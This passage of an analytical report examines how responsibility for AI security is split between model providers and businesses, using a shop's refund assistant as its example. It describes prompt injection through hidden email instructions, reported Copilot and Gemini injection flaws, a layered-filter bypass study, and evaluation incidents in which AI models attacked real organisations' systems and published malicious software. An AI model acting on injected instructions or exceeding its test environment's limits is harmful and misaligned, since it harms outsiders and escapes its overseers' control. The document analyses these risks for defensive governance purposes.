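The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the principles for vendor models in a shorter and softer form. It acknowledges that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but still describes it as sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to validate the model with its own staff or outside experts. The bank should also keep comparing the model's output with actual outcomes, and document any changes made to suit its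 business.

The card standard does not require this comparison. Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring model. The vendor may be able to prove that the model predicted defaults well for other lenders, but the bank can test the model on its own borrowers. If more of them default than the model predicted, the bank can adjust the scores or stop using them, even if it never sees the code. The vendor's attestation cannot replace this test, since the vendor may have no data on the bank's customers.

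However, the new guidance does not cover the foundation models that banks use to build chatbots. A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that these models are still subject to a bank's general risk management. A bank using one therefore has guidance about its relationship with the provider but no detailed federal model-risk guidance on how to validate the model. In the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), the agencies said they planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic models.

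### Certificates instead of checks

In practice, a customer often cannot get what these schemes tell it to ask for. According to a 2014 article for merchants' lawyers on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, providers commonly refuse to hand over their Reports on Compliance, promise continuous compliance, compensate merchants for unauthorised access to card data, or allow audits after signing. The article is based on experience and gives no numbers, and contracts have changed since then. But the imbalance in bargaining power behind the refusals persists. In May 2026 the Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group, described banks' "structural dependence" on a few very large technology companies. Small shops presumably have even less choice of supplier than banks do.

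Large cloud companies reasonably reply that thousands of customers cannot all walk through a data centre, and that letting them try would create a security problem. One competent auditor can do the work once and share the result. Amazon, for example, lets customers download its audit reports from an online portal. Most customers would probably learn more from a good report than from an inspection by staff who have never audited a data centre.

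The provider normally chooses and pays the auditor, and the customer may only want proof that it asked for evidence. A certificate then meets the needs of everyone involved even if nobody has considered whether it covers the customer's risk. A procurement form with a single box for "SOC 2 received" can encourage this, and the US agencies' complaint about checklists suggests that supervision can too.

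One proposed improvement is for banks to share assessments of providers. In November 2026 three US industry groups founded the Third-Party Assessments and Standards Council, which plans voluntary standards and common assessments that several banks can use. The FDIC and state regulators will observe but will not certify anyone. According to National Law Review's *FDIC and State Banking Regulators Announce Support for T-PASC Initiative* (2026), a bank must still make its own contracting decisions and monitor the provider. The scheme could spare small banks a lot of duplicated work, but it does not by itself give them any right to see what a provider refuses to disclose.

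Legal requirements seem to change contracts more effectively. After the EU adopted DORA, the largest cloud companies offered financial customers contract addenda designed to meet its requirements. A bank in the EU can get such terms because its competitors need them too, but an online shop has no equivalent legal requirement to rely on.

### Does assurance prevent breaches?

There is little direct evidence. Heartland Payment Systems, a US card processor, passed a PCI DSS assessment in April 2008. Intruders were collecting card numbers from its network later that year. Heartland disclosed the breach in January 2009, and Visa removed it from the list of compliant providers in March. A merchant that checked the list at the end of 2008 would have found Heartland on it. Heartland's chief executive later said the assessors' work had been of no value, though he had an interest in blaming them.

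The card industry usually answers that breached companies turn out not to have been compliant when the breach occurred. Verizon, which investigates many card breaches, reported in 2015 that in ten years it had not found one breached company that was fully compliant at the time. This finding gives little support to the standard if most companies fall out of compliance anyway, and Verizon also found that only 28.6% of companies still met every requirement less than a year after passing. Investigators are also more likely to find a fault when they know that an intruder got in.

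Studies of certification in other fields have had mixed results. The UK government reports that organisations with Cyber Essentials, its certificate for basic security measures, make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Some of this difference may come from the controls, and some from the kind of organisation that applies. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Untrustworthy sites had more reason to buy the seal, and TRUSTe had approved them.

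None of these comparisons isolates the effect of due diligence. That would require following similar customers, some of which examined their providers carefully and some of which did not, and counting the breaches at each. Assessments plausibly prevent some breaches, since they find missing patches and make companies fix them. It is unknown how many they prevent, or how much more protection a customer gets by reading the report.

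### Four conditions

A responsibility matrix and due diligence together let a merchant rely on work it never sees, provided four conditions hold. People seldom state these conditions because card security meets them well enough. A shop that wants to treat its model provider like its payment company needs them to hold for the model too.

1. **The requirement divides into separate controls, each with an owner able to carry it out.** The payment company can review its firewalls without knowing what the shop sells, and the shop can watch the scripts on its own page without seeing the payment company's network. If both do their part, the card data is reasonably safe. The division fails if the danger comes from how the parts interact, or if the party named in a row lacks the information or access to do the work.

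2. **Each control has a pass/fail test.** An assessor can look at the dates of the last two firewall reviews and decide whether the provider met the requirement. Testing can also rely on samples. Under PCI DSS, an assessor may check some of a company's servers if the sample includes every type in use, and can take a smaller sample if the company sets them all up by the same process. Ten servers are then good evidence about the other nine hundred, because the same setting has the same effect on each. If the assessor finds that the company did not follow the process, the sample should grow.

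3. **The provider's result holds in the customer's setting.** A sign-in system that rejects wrong passwords does so for a florist and a hospital alike, provided each meets the user controls in the SOC 2 report. One audit can therefore serve thousands of customers. Credit models are different, because a model can be accurate for one lender's borrowers and wrong for another's. This is why banks have to test them again on their own results, however good the vendor's documents are.

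4. **The result stays valid until the next assessment.** An annual certificate is useful if little changes during the year or if someone checks again when it does. Under PCI DSS, a company must evaluate whether events such as new hardware, major software upgrades, new data flows and changes of provider are significant changes for it, and some requirements call for fresh checks after a significant change. The new US assessment council likewise plans to reassess a provider after material changes to its business or operations, according to National Law Review's *FDIC and CSBS Back Voluntary Standards for Bank Service Providers* (2026). Such rules work only if the provider can recognise a change that matters and the customer hears of it. Verizon's figure suggests that this condition often fails even for firewalls and passwords, where a change is comparatively easy to spot.

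## Responsibility matrices written for AI models

A company that buys access to a model can base its responsibility matrix on one of several that organisations have already published for AI. The most detailed is the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS Open. CoSAI's governing board approved the framework on 26 May 2026 as guidance outside OASIS's standards track, so no company has to follow it.

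### Five layers and eight roles

CoSAI adds two layers to Microsoft's three, one for information and one for the model provider, and widens the usage layer to include the rules of the customer's industry. It spreads eight roles across these layers, including the agent platform provider, which supplies software that lets a model plan and carry out several steps by itself.

The table shows how CoSAI divides the work when the customer builds its own application on a managed platform, such as Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. The shop's arrangement with its model provider fits this case best.

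| Layer | Roles | Customer's part | Provider's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Users, governance staff | Compliance, staff training, usage policies | Usage monitoring, administration tools |
| Information | Data providers | Data governance, privacy controls | Identity systems, encryption, compliance certificates |
| Application | Application developers, agent platform providers | Design, safety systems, secure integration | Development tools |
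| Platform | Platform providers, companies that serve models, agent platform providers | Choice of model, decisions on fine-tuning | Computing, API gateways, basic guardrails |
| Model provider | Model providers | Evaluating models and choosing a vendor | The foundation models |

CoSAI's central rule is that there should be "exactly one accountable party per component", though others may do or support the work. CoSAI wants to prevent a familiar argument after an incident, in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud company blames its customer and the application team blames the model.

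Four tables apply the rule to 17 components, each with a single accountable party. The cloud company is accountable for computing infrastructure, the application developer for connections to data, and the organisation using the system for training its staff. The tables have columns for only five parties. Data providers and companies that serve other companies' models have roles in the framework but no columns.

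For the business layer, CoSAI cites SR 11-7 as an example of a rule for banks, but the Federal Reserve had already replaced it.

### Which cells break the rule

CoSAI also summarises the split for four kinds of service: finished software, managed platforms, agent platforms and rented infrastructure. Of the 20 cells on the customer's side, 11 are marked "shared". This need not breach the rule, because a layer contains many components and two companies sharing it can each answer for different ones.

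The summary marks all 20 cells on the provider's side "provider-managed", which CoSAI defines to mean that the provider owns and operates the controls. In seven of those cases, it marks the customer's cell "customer-owned", meaning that the customer is fully accountable and the provider offers no default controls. Both labels cannot be true of the same layer. The longer tables in the appendix suggest that this is loose drafting. On rented infrastructure, for example, the customer runs the application and the provider runs only the systems beneath it.

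The real conflicts concern single components. One table lists who is accountable for each kind of text that reaches the model. On a managed platform, the customer is accountable for its standing instructions and for user input, but accountability for retrieved documents is listed only as "shared", even though they are a single component and an outsider can hide instructions in them.

The entry for autonomous agents departs from the rule more clearly. CoSAI grades agents from level 0 to level 5. At levels 0 and 1, a person starts every action, and the organisation using the system is accountable. At levels 2 and 3, a person approves the agent's plans or watches it work within limits, and the application developer is accountable. At levels 4 and 5, the agent works alone while people handle exceptions or review the results afterwards, and the agent platform provider "assumes shared accountability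 with the application developer" for how the agent behaves.

With the shop's €100 threshold, the assistant works at about level 4 for small refunds and level 2 for large ones. If the shop wrote all the software, it is accountable for both. If it used another company's agent platform, two companies would be accountable for the small refunds and one for the large ones.

CoSAI (2026) follows the rule in a similar case from its announcement of the framework, in which a financial firm uses an agent to negotiate with suppliers. The platform provider is responsible for the engine that coordinates the agent's steps, the developer for the limits on what the agent may agree to, and the firm for the business rules. This division works if an investigator can trace a bad contract to one of the three.

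CoSAI's guidance is also inconsistent about who is accountable when a builder downloads open weights. Its component tables make the model provider accountable for model safety systems and content filtering, whatever the kind of service. Elsewhere, it makes a customer on rented infrastructure accountable for all AI-specific security and safety, including when the customer runs an open model such as Meta's Llama. The second allocation makes more sense, since Meta cannot operate a filter on the customer's machines.

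The fine-tuning row obeys the rule but may hold the wrong company accountable. It makes the model provider accountable for work the application developer does. This is defensible when the tuning happens on the provider's servers, where the provider could reject training examples or test the result. It is hard to defend for downloaded weights, because the provider may never learn that anyone changed them. CoSAI's definition of a model provider partly resolves this, since it covers companies that tune models and mentions those that significantly modify one for distribution. A builder that publishes a tuned model would then be the accountable model provider itself. It is less clear whether a company that tunes a model only for its own use would be too.

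The rule determines who is accountable, but CoSAI leaves penalties, liability and remedies to regulation, contracts and company policy. Being called accountable by CoSAI therefore does not commit a company to anything. Payment-card rules close this gap by requiring an acknowledgement of responsibility in the contract, and CoSAI likewise tells companies, in its implementation plan, to write the matrix into their vendor contracts. It is doubtful that a foundation model provider would agree to this for a small company.

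The framework's unclear scope is a bigger limitation for the shop than any single cell. CoSAI says its work covers security and excludes safety, hallucinations, bias detection and consumer privacy. Yet the tables have rows for "model safety" and "application safety systems", and the introduction cites an airline that had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot misstated the fare policy, with no attacker involved. The shop cannot tell from the framework whether the safety rows cover a reply that recommends charging a swollen battery.

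### What each vendor should supply

CoSAI sets out the minimum evidence a customer should get from each type of vendor.

| Vendor | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Model provider | Model cards, documents on training data, bias evaluations, results of red-team tests, a software bill of materials |
| Cloud or platform provider | SOC 2 Type 2 report, summary of penetration tests, commitments on incident response |
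| Agent platform provider | Documents on agent behaviour and on how people can override it, SOC 2 Type 2 report |
| Provider of finished AI software | Whatever applies from the rows above |

A model card describes a model's intended use, test results and known limits. In red-team tests, people hired for the purpose try to make a system misbehave. A software bill of materials lists the software components in a product.

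Of the suppliers in the first three rows, only the model provider does not have to provide a SOC 2 report or any other outside attestation. It can write everything on its list itself. CoSAI may have had a practical reason, since a SOC 2 auditor tests controls and would not normally judge how a model answers questions. Even so, customers get an independent opinion on the servers but only the vendor's own account of the model.

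The list includes evidence about the model's behaviour, which a PCI attestation does not contain. But CoSAI sets no minimum score for bias evaluations or red-team tests. A provider could satisfy the row with a report of poor results, and the shop would have to decide whether the results were good enough.

### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation that already published a widely used list of cloud controls, released version 1.0 of its *AI Controls Matrix* in July 2025. The matrix starts with controls and identifies which companies each one applies to. Version 1.0 had 243 controls in 18 domains. Version 1.1, released in June 2026, has 247.

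The matrix has five roles. Model providers train and distribute models, and cloud service providers supply the infrastructure. Orchestrated service providers run the platforms that connect models to a company's systems. Application providers build products for end users, and AI customers use those products. The shop is both an application provider and an AI customer.

*Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025) lists ownership as one of five attributes the matrix gives for every control, along with the control's type, the part of the technology it protects, the stage of the model's life and the threat it addresses. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* explains that the spreadsheet assigns some controls to the model provider and some to the AI customer, and marks others as shared. The Cloud Security Alliance has no equivalent of CoSAI's rule, so a control may have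 several owners.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) give the text of thirteen controls on the security of the model itself and the roles that should carry out each one. Control MDS-07 requires "technical measures for Model Hardening to mitigate relevant adversarial attacks", which means making the model harder to trick. The guidelines assign this control to the model provider alone because hardening a model requires access to its weights. This is a good reason, since a company using the model through an API could not do the work.

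The model provider and the application provider share control MDS-10, which requires "continuous monitoring of model performance metrics over time to identify sudden shifts". The guidelines assign both of them the tasks of revising the prompts used in applications, watching the metrics and setting up alerts, though a model provider does not write the shop's prompts and the shop sees only its own metrics. MDS-10 does not divide the responsibility between them the way the PCI Security Standards Council did for payment-page scripts.

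Some controls leave the model provider with little to do. Under MDS-11, the control on model failure, every party should agree on service levels that reflect the model's performance. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* also recommend that the builder support several models, track their quality, detect when one degrades and switch to another. The model provider's guidelines for this control contain only the service levels. This division makes sense for an outage, since a builder with two suppliers can keep working when one is down. When a model gives bad answers, however, it leaves most of the work to the builder, which cannot repair the model.

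MDS-12, on the risks of open models, requires the builder to check where the weights came from, test them for weaknesses and keep monitoring them. It does not apply to model providers. On this point, the Cloud Security Alliance agrees with CoSAI's section on rented infrastructure but disagrees with CoSAI's component tables.

The Alliance also publishes a questionnaire based on the controls, which has 320 questions according to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026). A customer can use it to question a vendor, or a vendor can answer it and submit the answers to the Alliance's public registry as a Level 1 self-assessment. Level 2 requires an audit by an outside company. A customer therefore has to check the level of a vendor's registry entry, just as it has to check whether a PCI attestation came from an assessor or a self-assessment.

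### Where Microsoft and Google draw the line

Microsoft qualifies its rule that security duties follow the task, since a provider may offer a control as a setting for the customer to configure. The rule is also hard to apply to a managed platform. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* makes Microsoft and the customer share responsibility for the design, tuning and integration of models. A few paragraphs later, it makes customers on the same kind of platform responsible for model selection, prompt engineering and fine-tuning, and accountable for application safety systems. CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes a model on Microsoft's platform could therefore cite a published document to assign responsibility for fine-tuning to itself, to the model provider, or to itself and Microsoft jointly.

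Microsoft states more clearly that customers must check what the system generates and make sure staff use it appropriately, whichever service they buy. It advises companies to begin with finished products such as Copilot, because these leave the customer with the fewest duties.

The publishers also differ on prompt injection. Microsoft's training page *Describe the shared responsibility model* makes the customer responsible for addressing it through input validation, access controls and monitoring. CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for the base model's susceptibility and the developer accountable for the guardrails around it. Microsoft does run filters on its own platform, so the two differ partly in emphasis. Still, a customer who read only the training page would not learn that anyone else is accountable for the model's own susceptibility.

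Google marks each control in its Secure AI Framework with the parties that can implement it. For adversarial training and testing, these are both the companies that create models and the companies that use them. The Cloud Security Alliance assigns hardening to the model provider alone. These assignments differ less than they appear to, because Google's control covers how a model behaves inside an application, which a builder can test without the weights. But Google's label only identifies the builder as able to test the model, and doesn't specify whether the builder is accountable for failing to do so.

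### Rules inside one company

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, has separate annex items on suppliers, customers and the allocation of responsibilities, according to NIST's comparison of the standard with its own AI risk framework. Elevate Consult, a consultancy, reads the item on responsibilities as requiring a company to define roles with every outside party involved in the AI system, and adds that accountability does not transfer to a supplier. The suppliers item requires the company to check that what it buys fits its own documented approach to responsible AI, according to Cyberday's *A.10.3*. *ISO 42001 Annex A Control A.10 Explained* (Edwards, 2024) describes a similar aim for relations with customers.

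These readings come from firms that sell compliance services, but they agree that the company must write down a division of responsibility and that the standard does not dictate what it should be. This flexibility is useful because, as the Cloud Security Alliance points out, a company can be a producer, provider and user of AI at the same time. It also means that two certified companies could each assign the same task to the other in their documents, and separate audits might not reveal this. Bregkou describes the AI Controls Matrix as a way to put the standard into practice, and counts 145 of the matrix's 247 controls as fully aligned with the standard.

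The PCI Security Standards Council published principles for AI in payment systems in September 2025. They are guidance, but the first restates an existing obligation that an AI system covered by a PCI standard must meet every applicable requirement, even though such systems often work in ways "not easily decomposed and understood". CoSAI divides a system into parts, then looks for an owner for each. The Council offers no method for dividing a system, and merchants that cannot do so must still meet the requirements.

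The Council also says that companies should log an AI system's actions and hold one person responsible for them, even when a large team runs the system, because an AI system cannot accept responsibility. CoSAI assigns responsibility for each component to a company, while the Council wants a named person within the merchant. The shop could use both approaches. For example, its contract could make the model provider accountable for hardening, and its own records could make the head of customer service responsible for every refund the assistant pays.

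The principles allow an AI system to act after a human approves, and a blanket approval is enough if a risk analysis supports it. The shop's €100 threshold is similar, because small refunds have one general approval and each large refund needs its own. This is only an analogy, since the Council's example concerns software patches. The Council also recommends validating AI systems throughout their use, because they can drift over time and give different outputs for the same input. An annual check of a provider's compliance status would not meet that recommendation.

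### Adoption so far

There is little evidence that companies use these matrices to divide work with their model providers. Employees of Anthropic, Google and Meta, which all train foundation models, contributed to or reviewed CoSAI's framework, but CoSAI notes that its paper does not necessarily represent its members' views. The announcement of the framework illustrates it with public incidents and an imagined procurement agent, and names no company that has used it. In May 2026, CoSAI observed that Amazon had published no shared responsibility model for AI.

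The Cloud Security Alliance has more visible support, though not necessarily for the matrix. Catteddu named nine companies, including Okta and Zscaler, that had signed its AI Trustworthy Pledge, but none of them mainly sells foundation models. The pledge covers four broad principles, such as transparency and privacy, and does not require companies to implement the controls. The registry would be better evidence, because a vendor has to answer the questionnaire to enter it, but Bregkou does not say how many AI entries it has.

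CEN has also made ISO/IEC 42001 a European standard, *Information technology* (2026). This makes it easier for European buyers to ask for a certificate, but the certificate covers how a company manages AI, not any particular division of responsibility with a supplier.

### The shop's assistant, filled in

The table applies the CoSAI framework, the Cloud Security Alliance's model-security and monitoring controls, and Microsoft's and Google's guidance to the shop's six failures. It assumes the shop writes its own software, uses the model through the provider's API and does not fine-tune it. A cell is settled if the publishers name a responsible party and do not contradict one another, and open if they disagree, do not address the task, or assign it to several parties without dividing it.

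| Failure | Prevent it | Detect it | Answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong policy statement | Open. The shop supplies the policy, but nobody sets how reliably the model must follow it | Settled: the shop, by checking replies | Settled: the shop |
| Leaked personal data | Settled: the shop, by limiting which orders its software fetches | Settled: the shop, by monitoring its tools | Settled: the shop |
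| Refund triggered by an email | Open. The provider hardens the model and the shop adds guardrails, but the publishers disagree about the rest | Settled: the shop, by monitoring refund requests | Open. Each company answers only for its own controls |
| Harmful advice | Open. The provider answers for content filters and the shop for application safety, and it is unclear which covers batteries | Open, for the same reason | Open, for the same reason |
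| Unequal treatment | Open. The provider tests the model for bias but cannot see this shop's refunds | Open. Every party should look for bias in outputs, but only the shop has the refund records | Open. Nobody separates bias in the model from bias in the shop's use of it |
| Changed behaviour after an update | Open. The provider records the change, but no model-security control makes it preserve the old behaviour | Open. Both monitor, with identical tasks | Open. The provider answers for versions and the shop for the application |

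Six of the 18 cells are settled, and all six assign responsibility to the shop. This partly reflects the choice of failures. A row for theft of the model's weights would have settled cells for the provider, which is clearly responsible for securing its training systems and files. But the table has only failures that the shop's customers would notice, which excludes this theft. The frameworks settle the provider's duties mostly where it can carry them out without knowing anything about the shop.

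The data leak is the only row with no open cells. The fault was in the shop's own software. Ordinary access control, which is already the customer's responsibility in cloud security, would have prevented the leak.

Some open cells in the matrix can be settled by a decision. The shop could agree with its provider that the shop will watch for changes in how the assistant handles refunds and the provider will announce new versions. The shop could also put its returns policy in the assistant's standing instructions, which CoSAI assigns to the customer. If the software instead retrieved the policy as a document, CoSAI would mark it "shared".

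Responsibility for harmful advice is harder to assign by agreement. The provider could filter replies about batteries for all its customers, but it does not know which products this shop sells. The shop knows its products but may have nobody who knows how a damaged battery behaves. If both accept the task, each may rely on the other to do it, and if only one does, it will lack knowledge the other has.

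## Whether a model's safety can be divided into separate controls

A merchant can rely on its payment company partly because card security divides into separate controls, each assigned to a party that can carry it out. No party has a comparable control over the reply that told a customer to charge a swollen battery, and some researchers doubt that a model's safety can be divided this way.

### The argument from context

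In their March 2024 Normal Tech essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. For example, a phishing email may mention a deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is in the attachment, which the model never sees, so the model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

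Applied to a builder and its provider, the argument runs like this:

1. Whether an output is harmful depends on the context in which someone uses it.
2. The model provider does not know that context.
3. The application builder knows the context but cannot change the model.
4. So no single party can operate the control that would prevent the harmful output.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about people who misuse models, and they expect their argument to apply less strongly to accidents, bias and prompt injection. The step about application builders comes from how companies sell access to models through an API, not from Narayanan and Kapoor.

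The claim that harm depends on context is well supported. Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, describe how Singapore's government technology agency tests its chatbots. They point out that a maker of aerospace parts may not worry about hateful content but could be badly hurt by a wrong technical answer, while some invented facts are acceptable from a companion chatbot but hateful content is not. They would not run medical-advice tests on a biology tutor. They also describe a refund chatbot whose owner wants it to decline any conversation about self-harm. If it gives a kind and accurate reply instead, a general-purpose safety classifier may let the reply through, because nothing in the text is unsafe.

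The claim that the provider lacks the context is weaker for the shop than for the phisher. A phisher has reason to hide what the email is for, while the shop wants a correct answer and can put its returns policy and product list in the model's instructions. But the shop has to foresee which facts will matter, and it may not think to mention that its torches contain lithium cells. The provider cannot tell whether the shop forgot something or had nothing to add.

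Builders can change some models by fine-tuning them or by downloading the weights and modifying them. Safety still can't be divided into separate controls, because a builder's changes can undo the provider's work. Goh and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training, and other studies in which adding document retrieval or slightly altering the standing instructions made a model less safe. A builder can do the last two through an ordinary API. The provider's test results for the model alone may no longer hold, even though neither company has done anything wrong.

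The conclusion still goes too far. The premises show that no single party can make the model answer correctly in every setting, but a control can be outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend putting most defences against misuse elsewhere. Email scanners, for example, catch phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them. Similarly, the shop's software could block any reply that mentions a returns period other than 14 days. The shop has the knowledge and access to do this without the provider's help.

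This does not cover failures like the battery, where the shop does not know what to check for. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that moving the checks to the application may also shift the burden of testing away from the companies that train the models. They want application tests to add to the provider's tests, not replace them.

### Refusals that need no context

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way do not help. His view is strongest for requests for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people. No shop or school needs its assistant to explain how to produce a nerve agent, so the context hardly matters. The provider is also the only party able to take responsibility for this control, because it can hire specialists and train the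 refusal once for all its customers, while a shop could not judge whether a dangerous answer was accurate.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that information about pathogens is already online, that the hard steps happen in a laboratory, and that most questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary biology. A model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of never helping a bioterrorist. Their objection concerned the models of early 2024, and a model that can guide laboratory work weakens the first part of it. The rest shows that a model cannot refuse every dangerous request without also refusing ordinary ones. A provider can still refuse requests that have no ordinary use and accept that it will miss some disguised ones.

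In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that some content is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They first included non-consensual intimate images, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person pictured consented. Many developers solve this by blocking the generation of any nudes, which they consider a worthwhile tradeoff.

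Their correction suggests a way to sort the shop's failures. A provider can take over a control that depends on context by drawing the rule so broadly that context no longer matters. Whether it should depends on how much useful work the rule would block. Refusing all nudes blocks little, but refusing all emails would ruin the product. A rule against ever advising someone to charge a swollen battery blocks almost nothing, so the provider could reasonably own it. No general rule can set the returns period, because 30 days is the right answer for some other shops.

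### Prompt injection in the shop's assistant

The refund triggered by an email is harder to assign, because the weakness lies in how models process text. The shop's software can label its own instructions and the customer's email separately, but the model receives everything, including the labels, as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and computes what should come next. Training gives the model a tendency to put more weight on text labelled as instructions, but nobody can list the exceptions in advance.

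Prompt injection resembles an older problem with databases. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and poorly written software included them in database queries. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never executes the data. Language models have no equivalent separation. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may therefore never be fully preventable, and advised builders to limit what a model can do if an attack succeeds.

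Even a perfect separation would not solve the shop's problem, because the shop wants its assistant to act on emails. The assistant should often grant an outsider's request, such as "Please refund my order." The hidden line is illegitimate because it asks for something the shop's rules do not allow, and only the shop can say what those rules are.

Both companies can still reduce the risk. The provider can train the model against simulated attacks, scan inputs for known attack patterns, publish how often attacks succeed in its tests and watch for the same attack across many customers. The shop can make its software refund only orders that belong to the sender, apply the €100 threshold, cap total daily refunds and remove text that human readers can't see. Most of the shop's limits work even if an attacker fully controls the model's output, but they do not stop a fraudster from getting €90 back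 for a torch he means to keep.

### Judging four parties separately

CoSAI illustrates its framework with a similar incident, in which an injection gets past a chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data from a connected database. CoSAI divides accountability among four parties, so investigators can ask which controls failed and who must repair each one. The last column of the table shows whether an investigator could judge each part without examining the others.

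| Party | What it answers for | Can someone judge it separately? |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's susceptibility to injection, and documenting known weaknesses | The documents, yes. The susceptibility, only against an agreed level, and CoSAI gives none |
| Platform provider | Isolation between its customers | Yes, by testing it |
| Application developer | Guardrails, input checks and limits on data access | The access limits, yes. The guardrails matter only for attacks that would fool the model |
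| Deploying organisation | Classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may reach, and handling incidents | Mostly, from its records |

Dividing safety into separate controls works fairly well for data leaks, because an investigator can tell from the code alone whether the developer's access limits would have prevented the leak, however easily the model could be tricked.

The refund is different, because the assistant needs access to refunds to do its job. The access limits reduce the loss, and the rest depends on the model and the guardrails. If being open to manipulation counts as a failure, every provider fails, since attackers can fool every current model some of the time. If the provider only has to disclose the weakness, a paragraph in the model card meets its duty, and the developer is responsible for the remaining risk. The shop and its provider could agree on a maximum failure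 rate for a fixed set of test attacks, which would be possible to judge, but fraudsters would also use attacks outside the set.

### How vendors have answered reports of injection

Vendors do not always accept even the part that CoSAI gives them. *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, a 2026 opinion piece in Security Boulevard, says that when researchers at the writer's company reported flaws in several AI tools, vendors almost universally replied that the flaws were not their problem. They took responsibility for the security of the model but treated prompt injection, browser flaws and user error as out of scope. The piece is weak evidence of how common this response is, because it names no vendor and the writer's company has an interest in vendors taking such flaws seriously.

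In 2025, Microsoft and Google responded differently to reports that hidden instructions could manipulate their AI assistants. Researchers at Aim Security found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, which reads a company's mail and documents, send internal data to an outsider. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and told customers they didn't need to do anything. A few months later, the security firm FireTail reported that text invisible to people could carry instructions to Google's Gemini assistant. Google classified this as social engineering, meaning a trick played on the user, rather than a security bug.

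Microsoft and Google each ran the whole product, from the model to the mailbox, so control over the system does not explain why one accepted responsibility and the other did not. Severity may explain part of the difference, since the Copilot flaw needed no mistake by the user. A builder that finds an injection flaw cannot tell from a responsibility matrix whether the provider will accept responsibility for it.

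### Why two good controls may not add up

Suppose the shop and its provider settle all this. The provider shows that its model resists 99% of hostile emails, and the shop adds a filter that also stops 99%. It is tempting to multiply the two miss rates and conclude that one hostile email in 10,000 will succeed. That is correct only if the filter is no worse at catching the emails that fool the model than at catching any others. In general:

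expected successes = attempts × share that fool the model × share of those that the filter also misses

The table applies this to 1,000 hostile emails, of which 10 would fool the model.

| Share of those 10 emails that the filter also misses | Expected successes |
|---|---|
| 1% (the misses are independent) | 0.1 |
| 10% | 1 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 100% (the misses coincide) | 10 |

Suppose the model developer and the application builder each run a control that meets its target of blocking 99% of harmful requests. If the two controls fail independently, 0.01% of harmful requests get past both, but if they miss the same requests, 1% do, which is 100 times as many. Each company's test results are identical in both cases because they don't measure how often the two controls fail together. A responsibility matrix that lists each control separately doesn't make either company responsible for that joint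 failure rate.

Recent work suggests that independent failure is a poor assumption. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture had more errors in common, and the larger, more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across providers. The models were answering test questions, not facing attacks, so the figure cannot be used directly in the table. It does suggest that a filter built on a language model is a less independent check than it might appear.

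Attackers also search for inputs that every control misses. In *STACK* (2025), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues protected a model with one filter on its inputs and another on its outputs. Conventional attacks never succeeded on a set of requests for catastrophic misuse. When the researchers attacked the layers one after another and combined the results, 71% of the requests got through. A shop that tested its filter on ordinary traffic or older attacks could therefore find that its controls rarely miss the same inputs and still be exposed to a patient attacker.

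The shop can measure the joint rate by attacking its own assistant and counting the attacks that get past both layers. The provider can measure it only if it also supplies the filter. That arrangement is simpler because one company is responsible for the combined result, but the provider might well build the filter from a closely related model. The €100 threshold complements the model better than either filter does, because it doesn't depend on interpreting the email and so can't fail in the same way.

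### When the laboratory was the customer

Security tests in 2026 provided a harder case, in which the companies had more expertise than any shop. Irregular, a security firm, builds simulated networks where AI laboratories test how well their models can hack. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find hidden text. The laboratories are model providers, but here they were Irregular's customers and depended on its controls.

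Irregular's environment was connected to the internet, although the laboratories believed it was sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. One fictional target shared its name with a real website, and in four runs Claude Opus 4.7 attacked that website, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real machines. OpenAI, Meta and Google models were involved in similar incidents.

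Irregular built the environment and so controlled its network connection, but the right setting depended on what the customer wanted. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. Each exercise therefore needed an agreed setting and someone to check it. None of the accounts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular identifies who had agreed to check the setting before a run.

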